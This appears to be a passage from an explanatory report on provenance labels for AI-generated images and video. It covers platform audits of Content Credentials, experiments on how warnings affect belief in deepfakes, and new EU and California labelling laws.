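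There is no evidence that "Mirror of Reflection" led to any of these projects. A phone chip usually takes far longer than six months to develop, so the Qualcomm work probably began before the video came out. The demonstration was a single file that people had prepared and signed by hand. Both October projects address this weakness by signing images automatically, though on Hugging Face this covers only images made by people who choose a tool that does it.

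## Whether labels reach viewers and change what they believe

By 2025, several of the platforms that McGregor had called slow or unwilling had promised to read Content Credentials and show viewers a label. Journalists tested these promises by uploading AI content and checking whether a label appeared.

### Tests on live platforms

In October 2025, reporters at the Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials, including the phrase "Created using Generative AI". They posted it to eight major platforms using the default settings. According to their article, *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real. It put the notice in the description, which viewers see only if they click through, and called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. All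 eight platforms removed every trace of the credentials from the file.

Of the seven platforms that showed no label, the Post names only TikTok and LinkedIn as having promised to label AI video this way. Meta, which owns two of the seven, and Pinterest had promised to do so only for images. Snapchat had no apparent ties to the standard, and X had left the coalition. The test is therefore better evidence of how little the industry had committed to than of broken promises, and because it used only one video, it can't give a failure rate.

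Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest was the most effective at labelling images, but caught only 55%. TikTok labelled only the videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators.

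Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

A platform's score depends heavily on which generators the auditor uses, so the two audits should not be read as a trend. IPTC explains that LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Its 67% is the score that would result if each company's tools made a third of the files. Without Meta's files, LinkedIn would have scored close to 100%. Pinterest also scored 67%, by recognising files from OpenAI and Meta but not Google. The October audit used a different mix of generators, which included TikTok's own tool. Some of the improvement also came from Google,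 which had begun attaching credentials more consistently. This can raise a platform's score even if the platform changes nothing.

The mismatches come from differences in format. Google and OpenAI record in a signed manifest that AI made an image, but they use different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler version. Meta records this in an ordinary, unsigned metadata tag, so anyone can alter it unnoticed. Instagram apparently reads the tag and ignores the manifest, whereas LinkedIn does the reverse. IPTC recommends that generators include both.

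These conditions favoured the platforms because the files came from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and nobody was trying to hide the files' origin.

In February 2026, Young and colleagues posted one image with Content Credentials to several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credentials icon automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the uploader chose to add one. The label on those four platforms in this demonstration therefore depended on the uploader's honesty, the weakness that signing at the moment of creation should remove.

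*Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a more recent count, by Resemble AI, of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. Resemble AI flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI media, and two of those 3,379 files disclosed it. The company sells deepfake detection, so it benefits from showing that undisclosed AI is common, and some of the flagged files may be false alarms. But nearly all of them would have to be false alarms to change the conclusion that disclosure is rare.

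Platforms can also remove synthetic media or demote it, which makes it less visible. EU law requires them to report the restrictions they place on content, and *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined about 153 million such reports filed under "Synthetic Media" up to April 2026. Around 130 million reported removals, 19 million reported demotions, and only 1.4 million, or 0.9%, reported labels. Sekwenz warns that platforms may apply many labels without filing these reports, so the figures don't measure how often platforms label content.

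Even a correct label may come too late. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready*, a reprint of a New York Times article from late 2025, describes labels that appeared after thousands or millions of people had watched a video. The Times also analysed more than 3,000 users' comments on a fake TikTok interview about selling food stamps for cash, and found that nearly two-thirds of the commenters responded as if the interview were real.

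### Noticing and understanding the label

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the Schick video. It tested a C2PA icon in the top right corner of each image or video, where Truepic's player also put it. Clicking the icon opened a panel with the file's history. The 595 participants, from the US and the UK, rated nine images and videos in an imitation Twitter feed, then rated the same nine again with the icons added.

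With the panel, people's trust in deceptive composites (pictures assembled from several sources) fell by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, and their belief in the claims attached to them fell by nearly 0.9. No group rated the plain feed twice, so some of the change may have come from seeing the pictures a second time.

Faulty credentials did more harm to accurate media. When the panel described an accurate item's provenance as invalid, belief in the claim attached to it fell by 1.24 points. An "incomplete" record, which can result from simply editing a photo in software that doesn't support C2PA, lowered belief by 0.45 points. Participants treated a problem with the record as a problem with the item itself. Two of the five researchers worked at Adobe and one at the BBC, both early backers of this kind of credential, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

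Feng and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the icon unprompted, because they showed everyone a guide to it before the second round. But a couple of participants wrote that they would have missed it without the guide. The results did not differ significantly among the three icon designs or among the four names for the credentials, which included "Content Credentials".

This matters for the Schick video because the icon was always visible, but the statement that AI had made the video was in a panel that appeared on hover. A viewer who ignored the icon did not see that statement, and a viewer on a phone had no cursor to hover with. Feng and colleagues' results describe people who already know what the icon is for, so the effect was probably smaller for someone who came across the embedded video on a news site.

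Labels that viewers can see without clicking have measurable effects. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), a label on a post with an AI-generated image reduced belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The larger reduction is roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of belief to the 40th. People also became less willing to share the posts, though this effect was weaker.

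Viewers can still misjudge whether a video is authentic when an explanation appears next to it. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to tell authentic videos of robots from computer-generated ones. They were right 62% of the time without help. A disclosure explaining the visuals raised this by 4.7 percentage points, so participants still misjudged about a third of the videos.

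### Believing the label and the video

A viewer can read a label, accept it and still be influenced by the video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments with 673 people in total, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*.

In the second experiment, participants learned about a fictional local official, John Carter, and watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, in which he admits taking a bribe. Some watched a deepfake version after reading a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake", and others watched the deepfake without a warning. A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

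The average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one and −0.29 in the control group, so the warning removed a little under two-thirds of the video's effect. Across the three experiments, about half of those who had received a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on its content to conclude that the person was guilty, so disbelief in the warning does not explain the remaining effect. The pattern was similar in the third experiment, which used newer technology and a milder offence, a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat.

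Carter was a character in a story, and participants may have judged him guilty within it, much as film audiences judge a character without believing in the events. That would explain some of these results, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule it out. The three groups just described were also small, with 34 to 48 people in each. But *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a separate study in which deepfakes reduced support for political candidates even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

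Clark and Lewandowsky showed viewers a plainly worded warning before the video started. A hover panel would probably have less effect, because viewers have usually begun watching by the time they hover over the icon.

Clark and Lewandowsky also put the warning on genuine footage, which made people more likely to think it was fake. This experimental result supports the worry that a false AI label could help someone caught on camera. A general reminder that deepfakes exist did not change whether people thought the video was fake, but it made them less sure of Carter's guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such reminders because they may encourage distrust of all video.

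The synthetic Schick in "Mirror of Reflection" makes an argument about media, not a confession, and a viewer who learns that she is synthetic has no particular reason to reject it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a consistent result from an experiment with text. Researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human expert as the author, 92% believed the label, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds. This is a problem for fabricated evidence, but it is not obviously a failure for arguments, which can be good whoever wrote them.

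### What people infer from a missing label

Labelling only some content may make the rest look more credible. The evidence comes mainly from fact-checking. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) cites earlier research in which marking some false news stories as false made people more inclined to believe and share the unmarked false ones. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. According to a summary in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain their labelling policy to participants.

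A missing AI label might imply less about truth than a missing fact-check, because an AI label describes how someone made a picture rather than whether a story is true. But it could still lead viewers to mistake a deepfake for real footage.

Two experiments hint that people judge labels by what surrounds them. In one by Jakesch and colleagues, which the same summary covers, participants read Airbnb profiles written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Feng and colleagues found that an ordinary credentials icon earned slightly more trust, by 0.08 points, when other items in the feed had faulty credentials. Neither experiment tested unlabelled AI video, but social media users do see a mixture of human and AI content. In March 2026, the five platforms that Indicator audited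 missed between a third and six-sevenths of the AI content it posted.

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that the remedy of treating anything without credentials as suspect requires credentials on all content, including genuine footage. They add that this brings back the trade-off between coverage and privacy that critics had raised about Schick's slogan.

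### Truepic's assessment in 2025

Truepic was also disappointed with progress when it looked back at the video in 2025. It wrote that AI tools had spread faster than Content Credentials, and that most AI platforms had not adopted responsible labelling and might never do so. To show how far the tools had come, it made a similar video in ten minutes, for free, from one uploaded picture and with no coding or training. The original had taken a rented studio and months of work. Truepic itself judged the new version less artistic but equally lifelike.

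The remake strengthens the case for automatic labels. Schick said in the same article that a teenager can make a deepfake on a phone, and signing deepfakes by hand cannot work when they are that easy to make.

Truepic's diagnosis is incomplete, however. Truepic blamed the companies that make AI tools and did not discuss the social platforms, which McGregor and Ibrahim had criticised in 2023. In the Washington Post's test, the generator attached credentials, but the platforms removed them. Viewers see fewer labels both when tools omit credentials and when platforms don't display them. If half of all AI videos carried credentials and platforms displayed half of those, three-quarters of AI videos would reach viewers unlabelled, and viewers could still overlook the icon on the rest.

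### What has changed since 2023

Signing AI output is no longer new. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the leading image generators as of 1 October 2026. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 attaches C2PA credentials and adds SynthID, a watermark that Google developed and uses in its own generators. But anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 and run it on their own hardware, where the safeguards of a hosted service do not apply.

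Signing has also reached genuine photographs on a very popular phone. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes Reference Image, a feature of the iPhone 18 Pro that Apple announced in September 2026. When the user turns it on, the camera sensor signs the raw picture data before it leaves the hardware, and the phone stores the signed data as a kind of digital negative. If the user later wants to prove that a photo is real, Apple's servers check the negative, turn it into a viewable image and sign the result. Every such image carries the same Apple signature, so the signature does not identify the photographer.

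This partly addresses the complaint in 2023 that viewers mostly want to know that real footage is real. It also fits Gregory's view that provenance for genuine media should be voluntary. But the feature is for photographs, and Apple uses its own system rather than simply adopting C2PA. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the fraud checks look for photographs of a screen, the trick the ACLU described.

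Platforms have started to put more pressure on the people who post. In September 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called the company's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", as Bell (2026) reported for Engadget. On 2 December, Instagram gave creators more responsibility for labelling AI images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). The same day, *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Facebook would limit the reach of unlabelled AI content. That penalty works only if Facebook can recognise such content. X, by contrast, is testing automatic detection (Hutchinson, November 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

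The law now requires some labelling. EU rules on labelling deepfakes began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Output from AI generators must also carry machine-readable marks, though Elevate Consult reports that generators already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply. Since 2 August, providers in California have had to embed hidden disclosures in AI images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and supply a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that on 30 September the state extended these duties to generators with fewer than a million users. An amendment the California Legislature passed in 2025 requires large platforms to detect provenance data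 and show it to users from 1 January 2027, which addresses the failure the Washington Post found. A professional studio releasing "Mirror of Reflection" in the EU today would probably have to label it, but the EU duty does not cover people who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional purposes.
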